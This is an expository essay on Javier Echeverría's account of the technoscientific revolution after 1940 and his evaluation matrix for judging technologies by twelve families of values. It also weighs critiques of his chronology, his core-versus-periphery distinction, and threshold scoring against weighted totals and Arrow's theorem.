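# Javier Echeverría on the technoscientific revolution and the many values by which technology is judged

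## How science became technoscience

Javier Echeverría, a Spanish philosopher of science, holds that research changed in kind after about 1940, when governments, armies and firms joined scientists in doing it. He calls the new kind of research technoscience. In it, scientists, engineers, business people, politicians and often soldiers act together and use knowledge as a means to action. Echeverría concludes that if a technology is the work of many groups with different aims, no single standard, such as truth, efficiency, profit or ethics, is enough to judge it, and several kinds of value have to be applied at once. He sorts these values into twelve families and proposes a formal tool, the evaluation matrix, for scoring actions against them. Such work belongs to axiology, the study of values of every kind, including moral ones.

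Echeverría has degrees in philosophy and mathematics and a doctorate in philosophy. He has been a professor at the University of the Basque Country, has worked with the Institute of Philosophy of the CSIC (Spain's national research council) and has held a research professorship from Ikerbasque, the Basque science foundation. The main statement of his thesis is *La revolución tecnocientífica* (2003), "The Technoscientific Revolution". He describes how he came to it in *De la filosofía de la ciencia a la filosofía de la tecnociencia* (2010), an article that is partly a memoir. In the 1980s he was close to a school that reconstructs scientific theories as formal structures. Then he read *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Ian Hacking's book on experiment, and concluded that a theory of knowledge and a theory of method were together not enough to explain science. From 1992 he studied what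 scientists do in teaching, research, application and evaluation, and which values guide them. That work led to the 2003 book, and since 2006 he has turned to a philosophy of innovation.

### The word and its scope

In chapter 1, section 5 of the book, Echeverría credits the word "technoscience" to the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who proposed it in 1983 to avoid the endless phrase "science and technology". According to the 2010 article, the philosopher Gilbert Hottois and others had pointed to it earlier. Latour used the word to attack the idea that scientists work inside science while politicians, lawyers and investors wait outside for the results. Echeverría accepts this criticism but thinks Latour let the word cover everything. In Echeverría's own usage, technoscience is a further activity alongside craft, science and technology, which all continue. In chapter 1, section 7, he classes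 writing and printing as techniques, the telegraph and the photocopier as technologies, and computers and hypertext as technosciences.

Echeverría does not think technoscience has an essence, and in chapter 1, section 6 he gives an open list of traits instead of a definition. Most of the traits are matters of degree, and an activity counts as technoscientific when it shows many of them. He comes closer to a definition in the next section, where he revises an account of technology by his colleague Miguel Ángel Quintanilla. In his version, a technological action is a system of rule-governed, industrial actions linked to science, which agents carry out with instruments. They aim to transform other systems, get valuable results and avoid harmful consequences and risks. Quintanilla had also required efficiency, but Echeverría drops this requirement because efficiency is one value among others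 and a botched technological action is still a technological action. Technoscience arises when scientific actions such as measuring, observing or proving become technological actions in this sense, inside a national system of science and technology.

### Macroscience, 1940 to 1965

The first form of technoscience was Big Science, which Echeverría also calls macroscience. The physicist Alvin Weinberg suggested in 1961 that a project belongs to Big Science if it takes a significant part of a country's gross domestic product. A year later, the historian Derek de Solla Price estimated that science had been doubling in size every fifteen years. Echeverría treats size and cost as symptoms of a deeper change in who did research, under whose direction, and for what purpose (chapter 1, section 1). Section 3 describes this change in the United States. The federal government, which had mostly left science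 alone, began to fund it on a large scale. Scientists and engineers worked in the same teams, under managers who borrowed their methods from industry and the army. Laboratories adopted secrecy and discipline, and some eminent researchers left them for policy offices.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is Echeverría's model case. In his account (chapter 1, section 4), the physicists wanted to calculate a critical mass, the firms wanted revenue, and the project's designers wanted a weapon that would end the war quickly. The other aims were subordinate to this last one. Chapter 2, section 3 describes how this worked from day to day. Research on plutonium from a reactor built by the chemical company Du Pont showed that the metal underwent spontaneous fission fairly often, and this discovery in pure physics led to a reorganisation of the staff. On 20 July 1944 the laboratory's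 leaders gave first priority to an implosion design, while keeping the alternative programme alive, and the implosion group grew from five people to fifty within months. The director, Robert Oppenheimer, could move scientists between teams as priorities changed, and any theory was acceptable if it might lead to a bomb.

ENIAC, an early electronic computer that the Moore School in Pennsylvania began to build in 1943, shows the same mixture of aims and what happens when people no longer share a purpose. The machine had 17,648 vacuum tubes and cost about half a million dollars. If one tube failed, the operators had to start the calculation again. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to solve non-linear problems that defeated ordinary methods. J. Presper Eckert, the chief engineer, cared about the technical challenge. The military, which paid for the machine, wanted to calculate the paths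 of long-range shells. All of them got more or less what they wanted, but after the war they went separate ways, and the quarrel ended in court. Eckert and his partner John Mauchly set out to sell computers, the army built more powerful machines for its own use, and von Neumann toured the world explaining the invention to scientists.

Echeverría generalises from such cases in chapter 2, section 1, where he argues that the agent of technoscience is plural. Philosophers had usually pictured the knower as an individual mind or a community of like-minded specialists. The technoscientific agent includes at least a scientist, an engineer, a business person, a soldier and a politician, and may also include a lawyer, an investor or a marketing expert. In the next section he adds an ecologist, and names Greenpeace as a technoscientific agent that works from outside the system. The members of this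 plural agent act on different values, so conflicts arise within the agent itself, and these may or may not settle into a more or less stable balance.

After the First World War scientists went back to their normal work, but after the Second, on Echeverría's account, a policy kept the wartime arrangement in place. Its founding text was *Science, the Endless Frontier*, the report that the engineer Vannevar Bush wrote for President Roosevelt in 1945. Bush argued that basic research drives technological innovation, and that innovation, with the help of industry and government agencies, is necessary for economic and social progress and for national security. In *Tecnociencia, tecnoética y tecnoaxiología* (2010), Echeverría calls the report the first theory of how Big Science ought to work. It matters to him because of the justification it gave for research (chapter 1, section 2). The search for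 truth and the mastery of nature remained goals, but the state now paid for research in order to secure military, political and commercial predominance. Knowledge had become a means to other ends, and it could then easily be treated as capital, something to invest in, own and exploit for a return.

### Crisis, and technoscience proper

The system faltered between 1966 and 1976. The Vietnam War turned students and part of the public against military research, and budgets shrank. According to chapter 2 of the 2003 book, private funding fell by 36 per cent between 1966 and 1972, and the Defense Department's share of government spending on basic research fell from 20.1 per cent in 1963 to 9.3 per cent in 1975. The Mansfield amendment of 1970 required military-funded scientists to show beforehand that their work would be of real interest to the armed forces.

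Echeverría credits the recovery to two decisive measures by the Reagan administration, a looser patent law and a 25 per cent tax relief on private research spending. Private funding overtook public funding during the 1980s and had reached about 70 per cent of the American total by the time he wrote. He calls this new form of research technoscience proper. Firms lead it more than states do, and its first aim is innovation that will sell. Large scale is no longer its defining feature, since a small company with a good patent may matter more than a giant laboratory. Computing becomes the common formalism, as mathematics was in modern science, and researchers in every discipline use it to record data, run simulations and work together at a distance.

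Echeverría's longest example is the Human Genome Project. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, directed it from 1988 and reserved 5 per cent of the work for its ethical, legal and social implications. Echeverría notes that nobody would have thought of doing this in the 1940s. Then the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency behind the project, decided to seek patents on hundreds of gene fragments that its researcher Craig Venter had identified, although nobody knew what they did. Watson protested, the agency's director told him to stop criticising the decision in public, and Watson resigned in 1992. The patent office rejected the application. Venter, meanwhile, left to run an institute with 70 million dollars from a private backer, who also set up a sister company to recover the investment. In May 1993 a British drug firm paid 125 million dollars for 7 per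 cent of that company and exclusive commercial rights to the gene fragments. In chapter 2, section 3, Echeverría describes the database as having turned into capital, pure and simple. The conflict between publishing and patenting began within a single public agency, before it became a race between the public project and a private rival.

### A revolution in practice

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the American historian Thomas Kuhn argued that a scientific community shares a paradigm, a framework of theories, models, values and model solutions, and that a revolution replaces one paradigm with another. Echeverría thinks that most fields had no such revolution after 1940. The basic theories of physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics stayed in place while the organisation of research changed, so he calls the technoscientific revolution "praxiological", a revolution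 in practice.

The Hubble Space Telescope is Echeverría's best evidence because the order of events is so clear. NASA promoted the project from 1970, despite the doubts of most optical astronomers, who thought ground telescopes were better value. To win them over, it promised the data to every American astronomer, not just a few favoured institutions. Universities then had to sign contracts, join networks and computerise their work. Astronomers were already working in a new way when the telescope went into orbit in 1990, and the new cosmology came afterwards.

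Chapter 3 adds two further contrasts. Kuhn held that a revolution changes how words refer to nature. The characteristic languages of technoscience are programming languages, which are used primarily to command machines, so correct action comes before true description. A small fault in a particle accelerator or its operation makes the whole experiment worthless, whatever theory the physicists bring to the data. The second contrast concerns who decides. Members of a Kuhnian community share a paradigm, whereas members of a technoscientific enterprise may share very little. A director can finance two teams with incompatible theories to see which delivers, and the sponsor chooses between them.

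Practice and theory are less separate than Echeverría's slogan suggests. He admits exceptions in cosmology and genetics, and the second is a problem for his thesis. By his own account in chapter 2, section 3, von Neumann and the mathematician Norbert Wiener introduced a new paradigm in genetics, in Kuhn's sense, when they began to treat genes as carriers of coded information. Without that idea, the genome would hardly have looked like a database. So in one of his main examples, an early change of theory helped to change practice. The thesis works better as advice to look first at practice than as a general rule about causes.

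### Was there a break?

Echeverría acknowledges in the prologue that his evidence is limited to the United States, and he expects studies of the Soviet Union, Europe and Japan to qualify his claims. This limit matters in the Soviet case, where he hypothesizes that the Soviet bloc had macroscience but never reached technoscience because it lacked private firms and capital markets. But if leadership by private firms is part of what technoscience means, a country without them is excluded almost by definition, whatever research it did.

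There may not have been a break at all. De Solla Price thought the passage from small to big science was gradual. At a Stanford symposium in 1988, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky saw a continuum of scale, and other speakers agreed that the discontinuity was partly a fiction. Some historians date Big Science from the first cyclotron, which Ernest Lawrence built at Berkeley in the early 1930s. Echeverría's own example of Du Pont may be the most damaging to his chronology. The company opened a research laboratory in 1902 and set up a group for basic research in 1927. For its nylon project, it put scientists, engineers and marketing staff under one steering committee, ran the lines of work in parallel and spent more than 15 million dollars. The project involved private money, commercial direction and a loss of scientific autonomy decades before the period to which Echeverría assigns them. The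 Manhattan Project hired Du Pont partly because of this model.

In chapter 1, section 3, Echeverría concedes that every trait had appeared somewhere before, but argues that in wartime America they all appeared together, on an unprecedented scale, and became a permanent system. The claim of permanence is the strongest part of his reply, because historians can check whether the alliance of government, army, industry and science outlived the war, and in the United States it did. The rest is harder to test, because Echeverría never says how many traits, or how much of each, would make a revolution. He also insists that the older kind of science survives alongside the new, so a sceptic could accept all his facts and still call the change growth rather than a revolution.

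In his 2010 memoir, Echeverría lists others who saw a transformation in science: John Ziman, who wrote of "post-academic" science; Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, who wrote of "post-normal" science; Michael Gibbons, Helga Nowotny and their colleagues, who described a "mode 2" of producing knowledge across disciplines; and Henry Etzkowitz, whose "triple helix" joins universities, industry and government. He complains that most scholars of science neglect the military, and that the mode 2 writers look only at how people produce knowledge when teaching, storage and distribution have changed as well. The agreement among these authors is some evidence of a transformation, though perhaps less than he thinks, because Ziman, Funtowicz and Ravetz all worked in science policy, where the new arrangements are most visible and the surviving older science is easiest to overlook.

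Echeverría's theory of evaluation requires only that much present research involves several kinds of agent, who want different things and judge the results by different standards. This is a much weaker claim than that science has gone through an epochal break. The description also fits the work of the Du Pont chemists in 1935 and of Watson in 1992.

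## What is judged, and by which values

Echeverría regards the question of whether technology is good or bad as empty. In chapter 5, section 1 of the 2003 book, he follows the Mexican philosopher León Olivé, who held that we can morally judge particular technical systems but not science and technology in general. Echeverría defines a system as a set of human actions, not a set of devices. A guided missile or a synthetic drug may serve some people very well and others very badly. In section 2 he adds that condemning technoscience as a whole may satisfy the critic's conscience but is too imprecise to change what anybody does.

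### The parts of an action

In chapter 4, section 7, Echeverría breaks a technoscientific action into at least twelve components: agents, actions, what the agents do, the things they act on, instruments, context, initial and boundary conditions, intentions, objectives, results, consequences and risks. In a research proposal, for example, the agents are the applicants, and a committee judges them by their knowledge and record. The instruments include money and equipment, the initial conditions include the team's earlier achievements, and the boundary conditions include partner institutions and outside funding. The committee can admire the team and still object to the risks. Components also change as work goes on. The Hubble telescope's objectives, for example, widened to include observing planets as well as galaxies.

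The list need not have twelve components. In *Enseñanza de la ciencia y educación en valores*, Echeverría (2001) analyses teaching with a shorter list, which he counts as nine components in one place and ten in others, apparently depending on whether he includes the value system itself. His example of pupils failing shows why the breakdown is useful, since the fault may lie with the pupils, the teacher, the contents, the teaching materials or badly chosen objectives.

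Evaluators look at different components of a technology, so two parties can disagree about it without judging the same part. According to chapter 5, section 4 of the 2003 book, firms, armies and governments value technoscience because it increases what they can do. People who speak for social, ecological or moral values pay much more attention to consequences and risks than to immediate results.

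### Values as functions

Philosophers have long argued over whether values are properties of things or projections of people's preferences. Echeverría (2002), in *Axiología y ontología*, tries to avoid this dispute by borrowing an idea from the logician Gottlob Frege. A function such as 2x³ + x is incomplete, or "unsaturated", until a number replaces x. If x is 1, the value of the function is 3. Frege extended the idea to language, where "conquered Gaul" is incomplete until a name such as "Caesar" fills the gap. Echeverría treats precision, usefulness and every other value as functions of this kind. "Precise" has no definite meaning until somebody applies it to a measurement or an instrument. Strictly, the value is the outcome of applying the function, but he usually calls the function itself a value.

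Echeverría departs from Frege in two ways. First, he treats valuing as an action, so a person, group or institution must do it. Second, while Frege's completed sentences are true or false, most evaluations in science are comparisons. Echeverría writes these as v(x) > v(y), meaning, for example, that theory x is more precise or more fruitful than theory y. In his example, some leading German physicists preferred Einstein's theory of relativity to Hendrik Lorentz's rival theory when, he says, Einstein's had no empirical confirmation. The two theories did about equally well on coherence and agreement with the evidence, but the physicists found Einstein's simpler, more beautiful and more likely to lead to new problems.

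On this account a value has no timeless essence, and people can come to apply it to new things or give it more weight. Frege's concept of a function fits this account awkwardly, since he thought functions were as timeless as numbers, and each gives only one result for each argument. If a general and an ecologist apply "useful" to the same missile and reach opposite results, they are using two different functions, or one function with an unstated argument for the evaluator. The 2003 book partly fixes this by adding the evaluator and the time to the notation. These additions, more than anything in Frege, make values historical in Echeverría's theory. The formalism does not show whether the general or the ecologist is right.

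### Against value-free science

Echeverría (1995), in *El pluralismo axiológico de la ciencia*, had already explained why he needs so many values. He argued against the doctrine that science as such is free of values, or has only the value of truth, which he traces to the British empiricists. John Locke divided human knowledge into three separate provinces: the study of nature, which aims at truth; practical philosophy, which aims at just conduct; and logic. Leibniz replied that the three would always be in conflict, because each encroaches on the others. David Hume held that reason is inactive, so actions can deserve praise or blame but cannot be reasonable or unreasonable. The sociologist Max Weber extended the separation to the social sciences and asked scholars to show readers where they stop speaking as scientists and start speaking as people with a will.

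Echeverría answers that this tradition looks only at finished knowledge. Science is also an activity that changes what it works on, including the people it teaches. Since an activity can go well or badly, those who take part need standards for it. He finds that the standards differ between education, innovation, evaluation and application. In education, the most important standard is that anyone can learn the material, in any language. In application, people look first at usefulness, effectiveness and cost.

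He then finds values in three well-known accounts of science. The sociologist Robert Merton described norms, such as sharing results and judging claims impersonally, which bind scientists morally as well as technically. Karl Popper made the search for truth the aim of science, but his method also depends on openness to criticism and freedom of thought. Kuhn named five marks of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He held that they influence a choice without determining it, so two scientists can share all five and still choose differently. Kuhn added that if social utility were on the list, the choices would look more like an engineer's.

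This refutes the view that research involves no values beyond truth. It is less effective against a narrower form of Weber's demand. A follower of Weber can accept that people choose, teach and apply science for many reasons, and still insist that those reasons have no bearing on whether a result is true.

The American philosopher Larry Laudan is a harder opponent, because he accepts that science has values but counts only epistemic ones, such as truth, coherence and predictive power, as part of its rationality. In *Science and Values* (1984) he grants that ethical values are always present in scientists' decisions, but thinks they matter very little compared with epistemic ones. In Laudan's view, it is rational to prefer the theory that solves the most important empirical problems while producing the fewest anomalies and conceptual difficulties. He assigns a problem's political or economic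 importance to the "non-rational" side of science. Echeverría objects that this makes the research priorities of a public institute or a company non-rational by definition, and leaves philosophers with nothing to say about the most pressing questions about science.

Much of this dispute arises because Laudan is mainly asking which theory to accept, while Echeverría is asking which action to take. Physicists in the Manhattan Project could use epistemic values to decide whether plutonium underwent spontaneous fission, but not whether to build the bomb. Anyone judging a technology has to answer questions about what to do, and for those questions Laudan's restriction is not very convincing.

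### The twelve families

Echeverría sets out the twelve families in *Ciencia y valores* (2002) and again in chapter 5, section 2 of the 2003 book, where he gives between seven and about thirty examples of each. These are a few:

| Family | Examples |
|---|---|
| Basic | health, survival, pleasure |
| Epistemic | truth, precision, coherence |
| Technical | reliability, efficiency, ease of use |
| Economic | profitability, quality, competitiveness |
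| Military | discipline, secrecy, victory |
| Political | democracy, stability, power |
| Legal | impartiality, legality, transparency |
| Social | privacy, prestige, cooperation |
| Ecological | biodiversity, sustainability, cleanliness |
| Religious | faith, holiness, obedience |
| Aesthetic | beauty, elegance, harmony |
| Moral | honesty, dignity, responsibility |

Every value has a contrary, or disvalue, and some values are listed mainly because people fear the contrary, as with health and illness or survival and annihilation. Echeverría includes virtues and goods among the basic values, and he concedes that readers may dispute some of the placements. He treats ecological values as a separate family from moral values, even though people often speak of environmental ethics. Ecological values were the last to form a system. Early in the twentieth century, people in laboratories seldom worried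 about the waste from their experiments, but by the end of the century they did.

The families overlap. Freedom appears in the social, political, legal and economic lists, and Echeverría says that it can also be a basic or an epistemic value. Its meaning differs in each family. As an epistemic value, it is the freedom to investigate and teach; as a political value, it concerns what citizens may do and say; as an economic value, it concerns what firms may make and sell. These freedoms can conflict. In the quarrel over gene fragments, a company's exclusive rights increased its freedom to trade and threatened to limit other laboratories' freedom to do research. An evaluator who asks only whether a project "respects freedom" will miss this conflict. Echeverría adds that the meaning of freedom varies between periods and cultures, and between doing research and applying it.

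Values also depend on one another. To judge whether a hypothesis is plausible, a scientist must consider whether it is coherent, how precise the observations are and whether anyone could carry out the experiments to test it. Echeverría therefore speaks of systems of values and rejects what he calls axiological atomism, the idea that each value has meaning by itself.

### Core and periphery

In chapter 5, section 3, Echeverría distinguishes core values from peripheral ones. If an evaluator finds that one component of an action does not satisfy a core value, the evaluator immediately rejects that component and the whole action until someone makes a change. An incoherent theory, a device that does not work and an unprofitable product all fail in this way. When an action falls short on a peripheral value, the evaluator has doubts about it but does not automatically reject it.

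Which values are core depends on the activity. Echeverría says the core of science was epistemic and that of technology technical, until industry brought in economic values. The core of a technoscience always includes epistemic, technical, economic and political values, and very often military and legal ones. In 2003 he found ecological, moral, aesthetic and religious values mostly at the periphery. Exceptions included aesthetic values in video games and some basic values in medicine. He also thought ecological values were gaining weight. He meant all this as a description of how people evaluated technoscience, not as a recommendation.

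Echeverría offers thin evidence that moral values have a weak position. He cites the 5 per cent of the genome project's budget that Watson reserved for ethics and related questions, but that figure measures only how much study of ethics the project paid for. By his own definition, a value is core if failing to satisfy it leads to rejection, and a moral rule can stop an experiment even if no money is spent on it. To support his claim, he would need a record of projects that people abandoned, or refused to abandon, when faced with moral objections. He himself says that only case studies can show which values are core.

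Echeverría's account of science also shifted. In 1995 he included honesty, usefulness and freedom of research in the core values of scientific innovation, along with coherence and generality, but in 2003 he called the core of science exclusively epistemic. The earlier version is more convincing, since scientists reject fabricated data however coherent they are. It also shows why the choice of core values matters politically, because a government that treats freedom of research as core and reserves public control for extreme cases will have a very different science policy from one that treats public control as core.

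### Is the list arbitrary?

Echeverría says he drew his list of twelve families of values from observing how people judge technoscience. The theory does not explain why there should be twelve, and he does not claim that values have a natural classification. He considers the list provisional and says others can add families or split the epistemic, political or moral ones. Usually only four or five families matter in a particular case, and the analyst has to find out which they are, in what order people apply them and how much each one counts.

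Echeverría acknowledges that other schemes are more systematic. The philosopher Juan Ramón Álvarez Bautista divides values into communicative, economic and social ones, and by a second criterion into desiderata, requirements and nuclear values. His scheme has the advantage of separating what is desirable from what is compulsory within the classification itself, whereas Echeverría has to add that distinction separately with his core and periphery. But with only three broad kinds of value, an evaluator could more easily overlook ecological or military concerns, which are explicit in Echeverría's longer list.

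Observation gives the list only limited support. The cases in the 2003 book are American and often military, which may help explain why military values have their own family while educational values, which he had mentioned in 2002 as a recent topic of discussion, do not. Because a value can belong to several families and anyone may add a new one, it is hard to imagine an observation that would count against the list. It is better to treat the list as a checklist and ask whether it helps evaluators notice things they would otherwise miss. The overlaps matter in practice, because someone who enters efficiency as both a technical and an economic value may count the same advantage twice.

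The theory has kept changing. In 1995 Echeverría insisted that his first general values for science, such as making results public and teachable, were social achievements with no basis in human nature, and that science could disappear if societies stopped upholding them. By 2003 he allowed that some basic values might originate in the animal world. In *Tecnodiversidad*, Echeverría (2024) goes further and speaks of "vital values", which other animals also satisfy when they feed, move about, survive and reproduce. He calls the ways they do this "vital techniques". He cites work by Ana Cuevas on the technical capacities of animals, and says that the line between humans and other animals is not especially important for his purposes.

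The same article counts speech, dance and craft as techniques too. Echeverría criticises "technologism", the belief that traditional techniques are worth less than machines because they are less efficient. An old technique can remain useful and effective without being the most efficient. He also proposes technodiversity, the variety of technical practices, as a value in its own right, with epistemic, practical and social aspects.

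Vital values fit awkwardly with the 2002 theory, in which somebody has to apply a value. If an animal satisfies a vital value by finding food, either the animal is in some sense an evaluator or a human is evaluating on its behalf. Counting animals as evaluators would extend the class well beyond the scientists, generals, officials and ordinary users Echeverría had in mind in 2003.

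## How an evaluation matrix reaches a verdict

To judge an action by a list of values, someone has to apply the values to that action and decide how good is good enough. Echeverría does this with an evaluation matrix, a table that scores each component of an action on each relevant value. He developed it with José Francisco Álvarez, a philosopher of the social sciences, introduced it in *Ciencia y valores* and explained it again in chapter 5, section 3 of the 2003 book. He wants a civil method for settling conflicts of value because, he points out, war decided many of the early contests between rival programmes.

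### The procedure

Before anyone gives a score, each evaluator publicly declares the criteria they want applied and, where it makes sense, how much each should count. Echeverría wants people to argue about criteria at this stage. Otherwise the real criteria emerge only when a conflict breaks out, and whoever has the most power can impose their own. The procedure still allows personal judgement. A hiring committee, for example, may consider letters of recommendation, provided it fixes their weight beforehand.

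The evaluator then scores the action. The basic expression for a score is v_ijk(A_i), where A_i is a component of the action A, such as its instruments or its results, j is a family of values, and k is a value within that family. If i stands for the results, j for the ecological family and k for cleanliness, the expression gives the cleanliness of the action's results. The v is a function, in a sense Echeverría took from Frege. The full notation also includes the evaluator, E, and the time, t, so the matrix for a long evaluation is a series of tables. Echeverría accepts that the same evaluator may give a different score later, since an article may improve in its second draft and a referee's priorities may change.

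Next come the thresholds. Each value has a minimum, c_ijk, and each disvalue has a maximum, C_ijk. Echeverría combines them in one condition for avoiding rejection: c_ijk < v_ijk(A_i) < C_ijk. Read literally, this puts a single score between a floor and a ceiling, so that an instrument could fail by being too precise. His explanation attaches the ceiling to the disvalue, and it is clearer to write two tests, with d_ijk for the score on a disvalue:

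- for every core value, v_ijk(A_i) ≥ c_ijk;
- for every core disvalue, d_ijk(A_i) ≤ C_ijk.

A score exactly on the threshold passes, because Echeverría writes of rejecting only what is below the floor or above the ceiling. The tests leave out peripheral values, which cannot cause rejection. In 2010 he still wrote of maximum and minimum thresholds for satisfying values, so the ambiguity remained. An evaluator who thinks excessive precision does harm can enter that harm, such as wasted money, as a disvalue.

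A proposal that passes one evaluator goes to the next, and it has to pass them all to take effect. Echeverría compares the process to a series of sieves. A project may satisfy the scientists and engineers and then fail because no army or company is interested. People can appeal against a result or ask different evaluators to repeat the evaluation, and the courts come last in the process.

The last step is to evaluate the evaluation, which Echeverría calls meta-evaluation. Evaluating is an action, so its components can be good or bad, including the evaluators, their instruments, their rules and any pressure on the committee. He wants people to examine the criteria both before and after using them. He does not say where the checking should stop, although a second committee would also need criteria, which a third could be asked to review. In practice, authority ends the process through a court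 ruling or a deadline, even though the argument could continue.

### What the numbers allow

Some scores are 1 or 0, as when a device either works or does not. Others are grades, such as a teacher's marks from 1 to 10 or a referee's points. Echeverría treats these grades as ordinal, meaning that they rank things without showing how far apart they are. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal steps represent equal differences. A metric scale, such as one for prices or costs, has a unit of measurement.

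The kind of scale determines what arithmetic makes sense. An evaluator who thinks some values matter more than others can multiply each score by a weight, p_ijk, and add the results. Echeverría reserves weights for interval and metric scales, where it also makes sense to average the scores of several evaluators. On an ordinal scale, a 9 is better than a 6, but not necessarily by three units, so a total has no fixed meaning.

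In a footnote he relaxes this restriction, observing that ordinal scales can be converted into metric ones and that he expects evaluators usually to choose criteria that permit this. But someone must then decide how much better a 9 is than a 6, which is a further value judgement. A committee may also know exactly how many euros a dam will cost and how many hectares of forest will be lost, and still have no way to convert one into the other.

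Echeverría therefore relies mainly on thresholds. He follows the American social scientist Herbert Simon, who argued that people with limited time and information look for an option that is good enough instead of calculating the best one. Simon called this satisficing. Echeverría finds the same pattern in technoscience. Researchers keep a theory despite some anomalies, and owners keep a machine despite some breakdowns, until the failures become excessive. He thinks maximisation took hold in economics because money supplies a common unit, and then spread into a general theory of rational action. He also objects to theories that treat rationality as finding efficient means to given ends. Before a technoscientific project starts, evaluators usually judge its ends as well, so a theory of rationality has to cover means, ends and values.

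Echeverría remarks in a note that he does not favour maximising any value, and he applies this principle to his own book. He left out some of the formal apparatus for the sake of general readers, though he regrets the omission.

### Two invented projects

This invented example, which is not Echeverría's, shows how much the verdict depends on the choice of method. A committee scores two research projects from 0 to 10 on two values, rigour and feasibility, and two disvalues, cost and ecological damage.

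| | Rigour | Feasibility | Cost | Ecological damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 9 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Project B | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Threshold | at least 5 | at least 5 | at most 6 | at most 4 |

Suppose first that the committee gives everything equal weight, adds the values and subtracts the disvalues. Project A gets 9 + 8 − 5 − 6 = 6, and project B gets 6 + 6 − 5 − 3 = 4, so A wins.

Suppose the committee treats all four criteria as core and applies the thresholds. Project A fails because its damage score of 6 is above the limit of 4, and extra rigour cannot make up for this. Project B is less impressive but meets every threshold.

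The committee could also have favoured B by giving more weight to damage. If that weight is w and the others stay at 1, A scores 12 − 6w and B scores 7 − 3w, so B leads when w exceeds 5/3. But with any fixed weight, a big enough gain in rigour can offset more damage, whereas a threshold limits such trades.

Thresholds also suit ordinal scores better than totals do. Suppose the committee spaces its grades differently, so that A gets 7 for rigour and 7 for feasibility, while B's scores and the thresholds stay the same. A is still ahead of B on both values, but the totals are now 3 for A and 4 for B. The winner has changed even though the committee still ranks the two projects the same way on every criterion. The threshold results don't change, because they depend only on whether each score is above or below its threshold.

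A rejected project can pass after revision. If A's team reduces the damage to 4 by spending more, which raises the cost to 6, the project passes. Echeverría calls his theory "meliorist" because evaluators use it to look for improvements of this kind, one criterion at a time.

The verdict on Project A changes if the committee regards ecological damage as peripheral. The project then passes its three core tests, and the committee has only a doubt about it. In 2003 Echeverría found ecological values mostly at the periphery of technoscience, so a committee that copied existing practice would probably have let the project through. To stop it, somebody would have to argue that ecological damage ought to be a core criterion, and that argument is not in the table.

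### Several evaluators, one ranking

Echeverría says that evaluators usually disagree, and ordinal scores make it hard to combine their judgements. If there is a third project, C, a scientist might rank the projects A, B, C; a company might rank them B, C, A; and an environmental agency might rank them C, A, B. Two of the three evaluators would then prefer A to B, two would prefer B to C, and two would prefer C to A, so majority voting would produce a cycle.

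In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule, however clever, can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking and also meet three conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must do so too. The group's order of any two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two. And there must be no "dictator", a person whose preferences always prevail. An evaluator who has only ordinal scores on several values faces the same difficulty, with the values in place of the voters. The dictator would then be a supreme value that overrides all the others, which Echeverría's pluralism excludes.

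The theorem does not apply to a rule that only accepts or rejects projects, because such a rule does not rank them and uses information that rankings leave out, namely whether each project is good enough. Since the committee tests each project separately, adding project C cannot change the verdict on A or B.

This helps less when there is money for only one project and two have passed, because the committee then has to compare them after all. Echeverría suggests that a higher-ranking referee might decide, or that both proposals might go ahead until time, the market or society favours one. He counts higher sales as a rational way of resolving such conflicts, though not the only one. That may be reasonable for rival telephones, but it is a poor method when the damage is irreversible, and it makes an economic criterion decisive.

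Evaluators can also disagree about whether a project passes. Under the sieve procedure each of them has a veto, which protects everyone's core values but allows one hostile evaluator to block a good project. Under voting, which Echeverría lists among the objective procedures, the result can depend on whether evaluators vote on each criterion or on the project as a whole. If there are three evaluators and three core criteria, and each evaluator is convinced that the project fails on a different one, the project passes every criterion by two votes to one, yet all three evaluators reject it when they vote on it as a whole. The committee therefore has to choose between these procedures in advance.

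### Who sets the thresholds?

The promoters of project A would benefit from raising the damage limit from 4 to 6, or from making damage a peripheral concern. If they also pay for the committee, they may well succeed. The order of the sieves can also affect the verdict. If the funders judge first, they may reject a clean but unprofitable project before it reaches the environmental agency.

Echeverría is aware of the imbalance. In chapter 5, section 4, he writes that society cannot effectively control technoscience because technoscientific companies have allied themselves with political power. As a first step, he wants users to take part in evaluation, design and decisions. In 2010 he again included users and civil society among those who should develop the study of technoscientific values. Taking part in evaluation, however, does not give users control over the thresholds.

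Public declaration helps more, since anyone can see that a limit has moved from 4 to 6 and ask why. But Echeverría notes that many evaluations take place in private, and a firm that owns a technology may see no reason to publish its criteria. His procedure works best where a regulator, a court or a public funder can insist on disclosure. Without disclosure, outside critics can still use the matrix, but they have to guess the firm's real thresholds from what it accepts and refuses.

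### Is it relativism?

Echeverría denies that any verdict is as good as any other, even if verdicts depend on thresholds and thresholds depend on evaluators. In *En torno a la "Ciencia del bien y del mal"* (2008), a dialogue with Queraltó Moreno about Echeverría's book on good and evil, he says that some values are worth more than others, as are some evaluators and some of the things they evaluate. Following Olivé, he presents pluralism as opposed to both absolutism and relativism.

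Echeverría's denial needs more support than he gives it in that passage. He appeals to the different weights that values have within a system, but evaluators assign those weights, so a relativist could agree with him. His remark that some evaluators are worth more than others also raises the problem of power again, because somebody has to decide which ones. He makes a more promising suggestion in chapter 5, section 1 of the 2003 book, where he proposes a minimal system of shared values for technoscience and cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 as a precedent. If people with different outlooks agreed on a few minimums, they could appeal to a shared standard when criticising a committee that ignored those minimums. Without such an agreement, the verdicts are conditional. For example, project A fails if the damage limit is 4 and damage is a core criterion.

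Echeverría calls an evaluation objective when a standard protocol gives similar results whoever applies it. An objective evaluation still depends on which values the matrix includes. Two committees could get similar results, and so meet his standard, using a matrix with no column for ecological values.

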